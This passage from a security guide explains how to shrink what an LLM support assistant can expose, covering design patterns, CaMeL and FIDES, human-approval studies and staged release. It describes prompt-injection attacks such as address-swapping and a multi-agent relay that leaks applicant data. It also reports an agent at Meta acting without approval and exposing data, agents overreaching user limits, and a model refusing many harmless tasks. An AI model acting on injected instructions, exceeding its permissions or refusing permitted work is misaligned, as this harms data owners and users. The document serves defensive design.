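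Suppose the retailer builds the version of its assistant that gives the model only one verified customer's record. It expects one attack a day and decides it could accept an average of one leaked record a year. The success rate would have to be below 1 in 365, or about 0.27%. To show that it is, the retailer would need to test about 3 × 365 = 1,095 varied attacks and have none succeed. A specialist firm could run that many, and if all of them failed, that would be a reasonable argument for letting the assistant reply without human review.

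Testing could not realistically support the same argument for the first design, in which one successful attack might expose many of the 200,000 records. To keep the yearly chance of such a leak below 1 in 1,000 with one attack a day, the retailer would need fewer than about 1 in 365,000 attacks to succeed. To show that, testers would have to run over a million varied attacks without a single success, and an attacker could still find one they had missed.

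## Redesigning a system so that less is exposed

Changing the retailer's first design takes less work than testing it against a million attacks. A redesign can limit what the assistant reads, who can write to it, or where its output goes. Most of these changes make the application less useful, so it makes sense to start by removing access that nobody needs.

### Reducing what the application can read

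Delegated access, in which the application has only the permissions of the person asking, usually reduces exposure the most. Some platforms now offer this as a setting. Microsoft (2026) describes hosted agents with one control for whose data an agent may use and another for where its code and files persist. Delegated access hinders jobs that need several people's data. For example, an assistant that can read only one customer's record can't detect that forty customers on the same street are all missing parcels.

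Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. They would have helped in a case like Cline's, where an attacker stole publishing keys. They do little against an injection that acts immediately, because a ten-minute token for the whole customer database still gives access to 200,000 records. With short-lived credentials, the assistant also stops working whenever the service that issues them goes down.

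With masked fields, software replaces sensitive values before the model receives a record. When the model tells a customer where a parcel is going, it writes a placeholder, and other software inserts the real address as it sends the reply. Because the model never has the address, a prompt injection can't make the model repeat it. The drawback is that the model can't check the address for errors, so it can't tell the customer that the postcode is missing a digit.

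Narrowing the index is often the easiest way to reduce exposure, as with leaving out the retailer's 600 staff articles. If staff wanted to use the same assistant, they would need a second index.

The same thinking applies to tools. Alhindi gives each function its own channel and has the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, block any call the current task doesn't need. In Alhindi's test, the list of permitted functions came from the benchmark's own solutions. A company has no such solutions, so someone has to work out the list for each task.

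For agents that choose from thousands of tools, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval*, rank each tool by

score = relevance − λ × risk

where a larger λ keeps more of the dangerous tools off the list the agent sees. The risk ratings are shaky, though. Language models rated most of the 6,108 tools, and an expert who checked 150 of them gave exactly the same rating only 60% of the time. An application with three tools is better off with a list that a person wrote.

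### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs under one principle, that untrusted input must be unable to trigger any harmful action once the agent has read it. Their six patterns apply it in different ways:

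| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get a different action from the list | Requests that the developers didn't foresee fail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email | The agent can't change course when it finds something unexpected |
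| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified | The job must split neatly by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Corrupt the second model's answer | The planner handles answers it can't read |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Corrupt the data the program handles | The program must anticipate every case |
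| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the deletion | The answer can miss details of the question |

These patterns depend on limiting what can pass from the untrusted text to the part of the system that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, a malicious file can at worst be treated as an invoice. In the two-session design for the retailer, the first session picks one of ten request types, which conveys log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, far too little to hold an instruction. Adding a free-text "summary" field would let instructions through again.

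Planning ahead protects the choice of actions better than their content. If someone asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, an injection in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the text of the email. Most of the patterns also assume that the user's request is honest. At a support desk, the user may be the attacker, so the most relevant patterns are the action selector and context minimisation.

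### Closing the exits

A list of allowed destinations stops web requests from reaching an attacker's site, unless an approved site passes the data on, as happened in EchoLeak. Turning off automatic images and links removes another way for data to leak. The retailer would lose the parcel-tracking link in its replies, but ordinary software could add one from the order record, so the model never writes a web address. Restricting messages to a fixed recipient is harder on customers, because the assistant can no longer copy in a partner or send a receipt to an employer.

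Plain text can still hide data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could encode it in characters that don't print, which even a careful reader of the email would miss. Software should strip these characters before the email is sent.

A rule engine outside the model can enforce several of these limits together. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng et al., 2026) describes one that checks every tool call against rules that can refer to the agent's identity, the destination and what has already happened in the session. A company could use it to block all web requests once the agent has read a customer record. Connecting it to an existing agent takes about ten lines of code, but the paper reports no tests against attacks.

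Such limits also need maintenance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI sells the same trade as a setting. Lockdown Mode closes many of ChatGPT's exits for people who handle sensitive data, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says most users don't need it. By June 2026 it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones, according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, who approved of it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the effects:

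| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only, so results may be old or missing |
| Images | No images from the web, and possibly none in ordinary answers |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off, though users can upload files themselves |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
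| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

These restrictions would have blocked ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research and a live web request. They don't keep out prompt injections, so a malicious file could still distort an answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the restrictions prevent all data leaks.

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off connected apps in company-managed workspaces, so an administrator has to choose carefully which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing any write action, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. On personal and self-serve business accounts, users can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it a weak basis for a company rule.

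### Tracking where each value came from

Closing a whole exit also blocks harmless messages. A more precise approach labels each piece of data and stops only the forbidden transfers. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, does this by building on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison had proposed two years earlier. Willison explains it with the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". Suppose that an outsider can edit the meeting notes. The request would go through these steps:

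1. A planning model sees only the request. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, extracts Bob's address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the notes. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns an address and a document name.
4. The interpreter stores these as variables and tags each with its source and with who may read it. The document gets tags too.
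5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as one that lets documents go only to people who may already read them.

If the outsider adds an instruction to forward the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no such step. A subtler attack replaces Bob's address with the outsider's. The program then runs as planned, and only the policy check in step 5 stops the document from going to the wrong person. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, likewise says that separating the models protects the plan, while the tags protect the data.

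FIDES, a Microsoft system, works on similar lines. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label all data as trusted or untrusted and record who may read it. Text derived from two sources gets the stricter label of each kind. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both. One FIDES rule permits a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Another permits a message based on sources *x* and *y* only if

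recipients ⊆ readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

This is the same intersection that follows from David C's advice, applied to the people who receive the data instead of those who wrote the text.

CaMeL's planner must fix its program before it receives any results. The FIDES planner may open a variable and read untrusted text, but after that the rules restrict what it can do. It can also get a yes-or-no answer from the tool-less model, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, and act on that answer with much less risk.

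### Security and task completion

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES let through 21 with its rules switched off and none with them on. However, the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas an organisation labelling its own data won't know where attacks will arrive.

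The rules cost a lot of completed tasks, even with no attack under way:

| Tasks completed | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. Many of the banking failures were deliberate, because those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow whatever instructions it contained, which is also how an injection works. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, did better because it handled the hidden variables more competently.

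Newer models lose less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attacks per model:

| Model | Successful attacks, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% | 78.4% → 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% | 76.3% → 42.3% |
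| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% |

Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

GPT-5.5 completed 13 percentage points fewer tasks with CaMeL, and the attacks were already failing without it, so on these figures alone CaMeL seems a poor choice for that model. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded, and other models with near-zero attack success rates on fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. CaMeL gives an organisation a limit that holds even when someone writes a better injection.

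CaMeL offered less protection in this test than in its full design because the researchers set no security policies. Without them, it could stop an injection from adding steps, but not from replacing Bob's address with another. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to write its program before seeing the data. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than filters or defensive prompts, partly because its programs are longer than an ordinary tool call.

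### Newer versions and products

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents pass work to each other. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstrations, where every agent was protected by CaMeL, a user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. An injection in the applicant database passed harmlessly through two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its instructions to a third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

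To fix this, the researchers pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. No attacks then succeeded against any of the five models they tested, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%. The interpreter can also miss cases where untrusted data affects a value indirectly, by determining which branch of the program runs.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how researchers usually measure how much these systems limit an agent. The usual test counts a task as failed if the rules block one action, then compares the result with an unprotected agent that may do anything. In practice, many unprotected agents stop to ask a person before every important action, so it is fairer to compare how many approvals each agent needs. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a successor to FIDES whose planner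 is given the rules and plans actions to avoid breaking them. On AgentDojo, it cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Developers can already use FIDES in products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists confidentiality labels for public data, private data and data tied to one user's identity. FIDES's availability isn't evidence of how well it works in live systems.

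CaMeL and FIDES both trust the user's request, which is awkward for the retailer because its "user" is anyone who writes in. A planner that took a malicious email as its request would write a malicious program. The rule about recipients would still hold, though, and a support assistant can enforce it without the other mechanisms.

### Whether human approval works

Under the combination rules, a person's approval can substitute for removing a capability. The evidence suggests it is a poor substitute when people approve many small actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans the tool proposes. It also reports a study in which paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

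Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than usual. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) independently found a similar problem. People who reviewed actions one by one approved 40.3% of those that went beyond what the user had asked for. In an early sample of 94 people, those who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who reviewed each action.

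Reviewers make better decisions when they see more than an agent's next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An injection makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks to send that file to the auditor, the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. An ordinary approval prompt doesn't show the earlier step in which the agent copied the raw rows.

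The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
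| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of spelling out the effect is uncertain, since the adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 points, with a range that included zero. The volunteers were recruited through social media and had no stake in the outcome, so trained support staff might do better, at least until boredom made them less attentive.

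A useful review screen for the retailer would show which customer the software has verified, where the reply will go, and which record each personal detail came from. Reviewing 1,000 replies a day at 33 seconds each would take about nine hours of staff time daily. If staff performed as well as the best group of volunteers, they would still approve about a quarter of the leaks.

Rejecting a reply also doesn't undo the assistant's access to the data. Suppose an injection makes the assistant fetch a stranger's record and a reviewer refuses to send the draft. The record is still in the logs and in the model's input, where a later reply could draw on it. It may already have leaked through a channel that needs no approval, such as an image in the draft that loads on the reviewer's screen. The reviewer has also read the record without needing to.

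Alternatively, a person can approve the untrusted data before the model reads it. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email containing a ten-item to-do list. The reviewer approves the email once instead of making ten separate decisions, and can give it proper attention. However, a single mistake then authorises every instruction in the email, so the reviewer also needs to see any hidden text.

### The redesigned support assistant

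The retailer moves account questions from the mailbox to a form on its website, for customers who have logged in. When a customer asks where a parcel is:

1. The website takes the customer's number from the login. The model has no say in it, and the lookup tool has no field for entering another one.
2. Software obtains a token that expires after ten minutes. The database accepts it only for that customer's record.
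3. The model receives the question, the record without payment details or text written by anyone else, and passages from the 4,400 help articles meant for customers.
4. The model writes a plain-text reply. Software strips out links, images and invisible characters, then adds a tracking link from the order.
5. The mail system sends the reply to the address on the account. The model can neither choose nor change that address.
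6. The session ends, and nothing from it reaches the next customer's session.

After the redesign, the assistant can reach at most one customer record in a session, down from 200,000. It also loses access to the 60,000 past conversations, because it no longer logs in to the mailbox. Anyone who emails gets a link to the form, and staff deal with people who can't log in.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest similar limits for a furniture retailer's chatbot. They would either ask for the customer's credentials before an action or prevent the model from reading anyone else's data during the session.

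An attacker can still inject instructions into the prompt, but gains little. Someone who logs in with their own account can extract only their own record. Someone who has stolen a customer's password can already see the same details on the account page. In the remaining case, a customer pastes in a scam message without knowing that it contains instructions. The model might follow them and write a misleading reply, but the data would go only to that customer.

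The weak point is now the software that issues the tokens, which can still grant access to any record. A bug there could be as bad as the original design. But the software is ordinary code with no language model, and the retailer can test it by logging in as one customer and requesting another's record. The retailer should also require confirmation from a customer's current email address before the address can be changed. Otherwise, a thief with a stolen password could redirect the replies.

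The redesign makes the service worse for some people. Customers who bought without an account, gift recipients, people helping an elderly parent and anyone with a question about two accounts all have to wait for staff.

### The new scores

In ARC, the twelve-score method, aggregation risk falls from 3 to 1, because an attacker can no longer collect other people's records over many messages. Data egress also falls from 3 to 1, since the reply has one fixed destination. The other ten scores stay the same, so the total drops from 26 to 22. The table compares the two designs:

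| Method | First design | Redesigned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ARC average | 2.17 | 1.83 |
| ARC tier | 3 (high) | 3 (high) |
| CBRA product | 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 | 2 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 12 |
| Amazon's matrix | Scope 3 | Scope 3 |
| FIPS 199 confidentiality rating of the customer data within reach | Moderate | Low |
| Lethal trifecta | All three parts | No exit to an outside attacker |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Needs supervision | Needs supervision, unless the fixed recipient and the database's limit count as reliable validation |

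The assistant stays in ARC's top tier as long as one customer's record counts as regulated data. Even if an assessor lowered its score for data, it would stay there because it still scores 3 for autonomy, blast radius and reversibility. Its CBRA impact score falls from 3 to 1 because that score covers how much data one incident could expose. The assistant stays in the same Amazon scope because it still sends messages that no one has approved.

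The redesign cut the number of reachable records from 200,000 to one but left the ARC tier unchanged. The retailer should therefore record the number of reachable records beside the tier, so that whoever approves the release can see the reduction.

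## Deciding, releasing in stages and reviewing

Whoever decides on the retailer's redesigned assistant can release it, release it with limits, send it back for more redesign or refuse it. The inventory, path drawing and test results narrow the choice, but someone still has to judge whether the benefit justifies the remaining exposure.

### Four outcomes

A reviewer can reach one of the four by asking these questions in order:

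1. Can the application reach any sensitive data, whether or not its task needs it? If not, data exposure is no reason to hold it back, so release it.
2. Can it reach data it doesn't need, or is there a path to an attacker that the team could close without ruining the product? If so, redesign it and start again.
3. Does the law or a contract forbid what remains? If so, refuse it.
4. If an attack succeeded tomorrow, could the organisation accept the worst loss? If so, release it with limits. If not, refuse it.

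Question 4 assumes that the attack works. A low attack success rate can settle a close decision, but it can't make the loss of 200,000 records acceptable.

| Outcome | Evidence it needs | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Release | An inventory with nothing sensitive in it, checked against the live permissions | The product's owner |
| Release with limits | Tests of each control, an impact assessment if the law requires one, and a plan for stopping the system | The executive responsible for the data |
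| Redesign | A list of changes, with a test for each | The product's owner and the reviewer |
| Refuse | The path that nobody could close, the designs the team tried, and what would change the answer | The executive responsible for the data |

The person who would have to explain a leak to customers, not the manager whose team built the system, should sign off on a risky release. For a system in ARC's top tier, that may mean the board. A data protection officer should give written advice but not sign, because the officer is meant to stay independent under the GDPR.

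### What limits look like

In March 2026 a US Senate administrator approved three chatbots for official work, in a memo that appears in 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. According to the memo, Microsoft's Copilot Chat can't search drives, email or Teams chats by itself and has access only to what a staff member puts in the prompt. This limit is easy to understand, and it means a mistake could expose the text someone pasted but not the office's whole archive. The drawback is that staff go without more advanced tools. McDaniel (2026), in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*, reported that in September the Senate still hadn't authorised them, even though they were at the centre of the debate about regulation.

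The House of Representatives banned Copilot in March 2024 because of the risk that it would leak House data to cloud services the House hadn't approved, according to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024). Eighteen months later, the House offered a version with stronger data protection to a limited number of staff in each office. PYMNTS's *US House to Offer Microsoft Copilot to Members and Staffers* puts the offer at up to 6,000 licences for one year, which gave the House a natural date to reconsider.

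California State University, Chico, limits particular functions instead. According to the software company ManageEngine, custom versions of ChatGPT there can't contact outside services without the university's approval, and code runs without network access. Web search and deep research remain available. The ShadowLeak attack used deep research to extract data from a mailbox, so the university's exposure depends partly on what its users can connect to that feature.

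### OpenAI's checklist and expansion gate

OpenAI ends its August 2026 guide with a seven-item checklist for deciding which agents are ready for production or wider use:

1. Keep an inventory of agents and their owners.
2. Rank agents by the harm they could still do with controls in place.
3. Set an "expansion gate" that an agent must pass before its reach increases.
4. Limit access to the task, and require an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers.
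5. Test the safeguards with malicious instructions and inappropriate tool calls.
6. Review an agent when its tools, data, autonomy or environment change.
7. Make sure security staff can see what an agent did and stop it.

To pass the expansion gate, a team documents how the agent could plausibly fail or someone could abuse it, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. Security staff should confirm that someone has approved the agent's extra authority and that monitoring and recovery will still work.

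Suppose the retailer wants its redesigned assistant to issue refunds of up to €20. Until now, customers have had little reason to inject instructions, because doing so would show them only their own records. With refunds, they could make money from it. The assistant would read no new data, but the gate would require the team to consider this new motive for attack.

The gate is weak because it requires documents but sets no pass mark. A team could describe an attack accurately and still expand the agent. The checklist also includes nothing about refusing a system. The retailer could fix both problems by adding its own rule. For example, any change that would let a session reach more than one customer's record could require a new decision by the executive who signed the first one.

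### Weighing the benefit of each piece of access

A benefit estimate for the whole product can hide access that adds very little. It is more useful to ask what each extra piece of access makes possible. Suppose the retailer receives 1,000 questions a day and estimates how many each design could answer:

| Design | Questions answered per day | Customer records within reach per session |
|---|---|---|
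| General questions only | 400 | 0 |
| One verified customer's record | 850 | 1 |
| Every customer's record | 950 | 200,000 |

Access to one record lets the assistant answer 450 more questions a day. Access to the other 199,999 would add only another 100, mostly from people who have no account or are asking about two orders in different names. Staff could answer those 100 in a little over eight hours, at five minutes each. Keeping 199,999 records out of the assistant's reach seems well worth about one person's wages to the retailer.

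### When a refusal sends staff elsewhere

Refusing a system can also expose sensitive data if staff turn to AI tools that the organisation doesn't control. Surveys consistently show that this practice, often called shadow AI, is common.

HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* describes the broadest of these surveys. The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. Between a fifth and a third of them used AI outside the IT department's control, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*.

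Other surveys found higher figures. Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 people in the UK and US for the security company BlackFog in November 2025 (Rowe, *Risks of 'Shadow AI'*), and 49% used tools their employer hadn't approved (IT Brief New Zealand, *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed*, 2026). In Cybernews's August 2025 survey of 1,003 employed Americans, the figure was 59% (MarketingProfs). The questions differed, since a tool can lack formal approval without being outside the IT department's influence. BlackFog sells protection against data leaks, so it benefits from a high figure.

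None of these surveys measured what happens after an organisation refuses a tool. The closest evidence is an opinion from the BlackFog survey, in which 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed (TechIntelPro, *Shadow AI Risks Rise*, 2026). Managers may not enforce a refusal, since 57% in the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. An organisation can get better evidence by comparing its own network traffic to AI services before and after a refusal, though this comparison would miss staff who switch to their phones.

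Suppose 5 of the 20 people who answer the retailer's 1,000 daily emails paste every email they handle into a free chatbot. The chatbot's provider would receive 250 customer emails a day. That is a serious breach, but it doesn't justify releasing the first design, which could let a criminal take thousands of complete records. The retailer could reject that design and give staff an approved chatbot with no connection to its systems, so they have less reason to use their own.

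### Organisations that refused or withdrew AI tools

Several organisations have refused agents because an agent gets the access of the person who runs it. On 17 February 2026, Mid Sweden University banned three browsers with built-in agents. The university explains in *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) that such a browser can reach the user's accounts, documents and sometimes internal systems, and that a malicious website could manipulate it. The ban covers private devices when staff use them for work on the university's network or cloud services. A refusal should include an alternative and a way to reopen the question, and this notice has both. Staff may still use approved AI services that see only what the user enters, and anyone caught with a banned browser needs explicit approval before using it again.

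The same month, the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned OpenClaw, a personal agent that can control a computer. OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, attributes the bans to security flaws and data exposure incidents. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide Security Alert* says the company banned OpenClaw because the agent can connect to email, read files and run commands.

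Suppliers responded with versions for businesses. The Information reported that Nvidia was working on its own agent platform, that Perplexity had announced a version of OpenClaw, and that the startup Genspark was launching one that runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud. A separate computer limits the damage from malware, but it protects a connected mailbox much less, because the agent can still access it.

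In February 2026 the European Parliament disabled writing assistants and other built-in AI tools on staff work devices, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026). Some of the tools sent data to outside servers for jobs such as summarising email, and the IT department couldn't guarantee where the data would end up. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes the measure as temporary. Built-in features are easy to overlook because a software update can add one without anyone in the organisation deciding to release it.

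Dutch universities and schools show how a refusal can turn into a limited release. In December 2024, their IT cooperative, SURF, advised against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now because of privacy risks (VO Council, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). Amsterdam's city government also decided not to start a planned pilot, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risicos voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025).

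By September 2025 Microsoft had made or promised enough changes that none of the four high risks was still rated high. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks and nine low ones. SURF then accepted limited use, on conditions that included blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, and planned to reassess after six months. In May 2026 Kimmijser wrote for Microsoft, in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, that a further review had left the advice unchanged.

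The two medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and Microsoft's retention of diagnostic data for 18 months. Neither involves an outsider emailing instructions to Copilot. Researchers had already demonstrated such an attack, EchoLeak, and would disclose ReLeak later in 2026. An organisation that relied only on the risk ratings could miss this path, so it still needs its own drawing of the possible attack paths.

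### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets an organisation find problems while they can do little harm. The retailer could use four stages, each with a test to pass before the next:

| Stage | Data | Users | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented customers in a copy of the system | Testers | No attack reveals one invented customer's data to another |
| 2 | The 4,400 public help articles | Any customer | No reply contains a link from the model, hidden characters or a staff article |
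| 3 | One real record per session | 200 volunteers, with staff reading every reply | Every personal detail belongs to the right customer, and staff can stop the assistant in a drill |
| 4 | The same | A tenth of customers, then everyone | Monitoring catches attacks that testers plant without warning |

The retailer should limit the data its system can read before it limits the number of users, because a pilot with few users can still expose a lot of data. If the retailer had piloted its first design with ten customers, the service account could still have read all 200,000 records, and anyone who found the email address could have attacked the system.

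A pilot can also miss rare mistakes. If staff read 600 replies in stage 3 and find no mix-ups, the true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 600 = 0.5%, or more than two leaks a day at 450 daily account questions. A test showing that the database blocks access to a second customer's record is much stronger evidence, provided testers run it on the live system as well as the copy, because their permissions may differ.

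Staff approval in stage 3 follows AWS's advice to start with systems where a person approves every consequential action, and to use that experience to set controls for more independent ones. For the drill, OpenAI suggests practising with a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. Staff have to both stop the agent and revoke its access, because a token that another service already holds may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

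### What reopens the decision

A decision applies to the system that the reviewer saw. These changes should reopen it:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, data source or exit | The path drawing and the combination rules |
| A changed connector | Every action it now offers, with new ones off until the owner has reviewed them |
| A new model, including a fallback | The attack tests |
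| Growing memory | What it holds, how long it lasts and who can write to it |
| Wider autonomy | The worst thing the system can now do without approval |
| A new purpose or group of users | The impact assessment |
| An incident, at the organisation or with the same product elsewhere | The path involved, and any similar paths |

Memory is easy to miss because it grows without anyone changing the system. AWS recommends setting expiry dates, keeping separate memory for each user or task, and checking that nobody has tampered with what is stored. A new purpose also matters, even if the software stays the same. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA* warns that Copilot's risk varies with its use and suggests that health organisations may need separate assessments.

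An incident needn't involve an attacker. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes how an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question. The agent acted without approval, and sensitive company and user data became visible to employees who had no right to see it. Meta said "no user data was mishandled". OpenAI's definition of an incident also includes failures that could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect, so a near miss should reopen the decision too.

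The decision should have an expiry date as well, because staff won't notice every change. SURF's six-month interval is reasonable for a system that reads personal data.

### How permissions creep

An AI application often gains access to more data after launch without anyone changing the application, and a launch review can't catch this. If the application's login can read every table in a database, and a colleague adds a table of bank details for a different project, the application can read that table the same day. A staff memo saved in the wrong folder enters the search index at the next update. An engineer grants extra access to fix a fault and forgets to remove it.

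Small additions also multiply the number of paths. The retailer's first design had up to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths. If three teams each added one item to a different column of the path drawing, the maximum would rise to 3 × 4 × 4 = 48, even though each team would think it had made a minor change.

The remedy is to repeat the inventory from the live permissions and compare it with the signed version, ideally using software every week. Access can also expire unless its owner renews it. For the redesigned assistant, the most valuable check is a daily automatic attempt to fetch one test customer's record while logged in as another. If the attempt succeeds, the assistant should switch off.

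### Logs become a sensitive store

Investigators need logs, but a complete log can bring back the exposure that a redesign removed. If the redesigned assistant answers 450 account questions a day and the retailer keeps every prompt, a year's log will contain more than 164,000 conversations, each with a customer's record in it. The log would then be a better target for a thief than the assistant.

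Published advice conflicts on how much to record about an AI agent's work. AWS advises regulated organisations to record the prompt, the agent's reasoning and the alternatives it considered, because a list of actions doesn't explain why the agent took them. OpenAI prefers to record who started the task, which tool the agent used, where data went and what changed, with sensitive content removed or kept to a minimum. Buyers may have less choice about what is kept. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, warned that Microsoft stores Copilot's prompts and answers and that it wasn't clear for how long.

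The retailer could keep OpenAI's shorter record for a year and the full text for 14 days, which would limit the sensitive part to about 6,300 conversations. Only named investigators should be able to open the full text. If they use an AI system to search the log, that system needs its own review, since it would read both private data and any instructions attackers left in their messages.

### The decision record

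A decision record shows people who weren't involved what the organisation approved and why. It should name the owner, the data the system can reach, the routes into and out of the system, the evidence, the remaining risks, the conditions and the people who signed. Longer documents can support it. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), an impact assessment for Copilot by the Danish agencies Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long. Its first page names the organisation responsible for the data, the authors and the data protection officer, and lists a second version less than three months after the first.

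The retailer writes its record before stage 3, when real customer records first come within reach. The test results here are invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release with limits, version 1.0, 4 December 2026 |
| Owner and benefit | Head of customer service; answers about 850 questions a day |
| Data within reach | One logged-in customer's record per session, without payment details; 4,400 help articles; the system prompt |
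| Way in and exit | The customer's question; a plain-text reply to the address on the account |
| Ratings | ARC Tier 3; CBRA 12; one customer record within reach, down from 200,000 |
| Evidence | The database blocked all 500 requests for another customer's record; 1,100 varied injections revealed no other customer's data; impact assessment complete |
| Remaining risks | A misleading reply if a customer pastes in a scam message; a bug in the token software, which could expose all 200,000 records |
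| Conditions | Stages 3 and 4 in order; no memory between sessions; full logs for 14 days only |
| How to stop it | The security manager on duty turns off the assistant and the token software, and staff take over |
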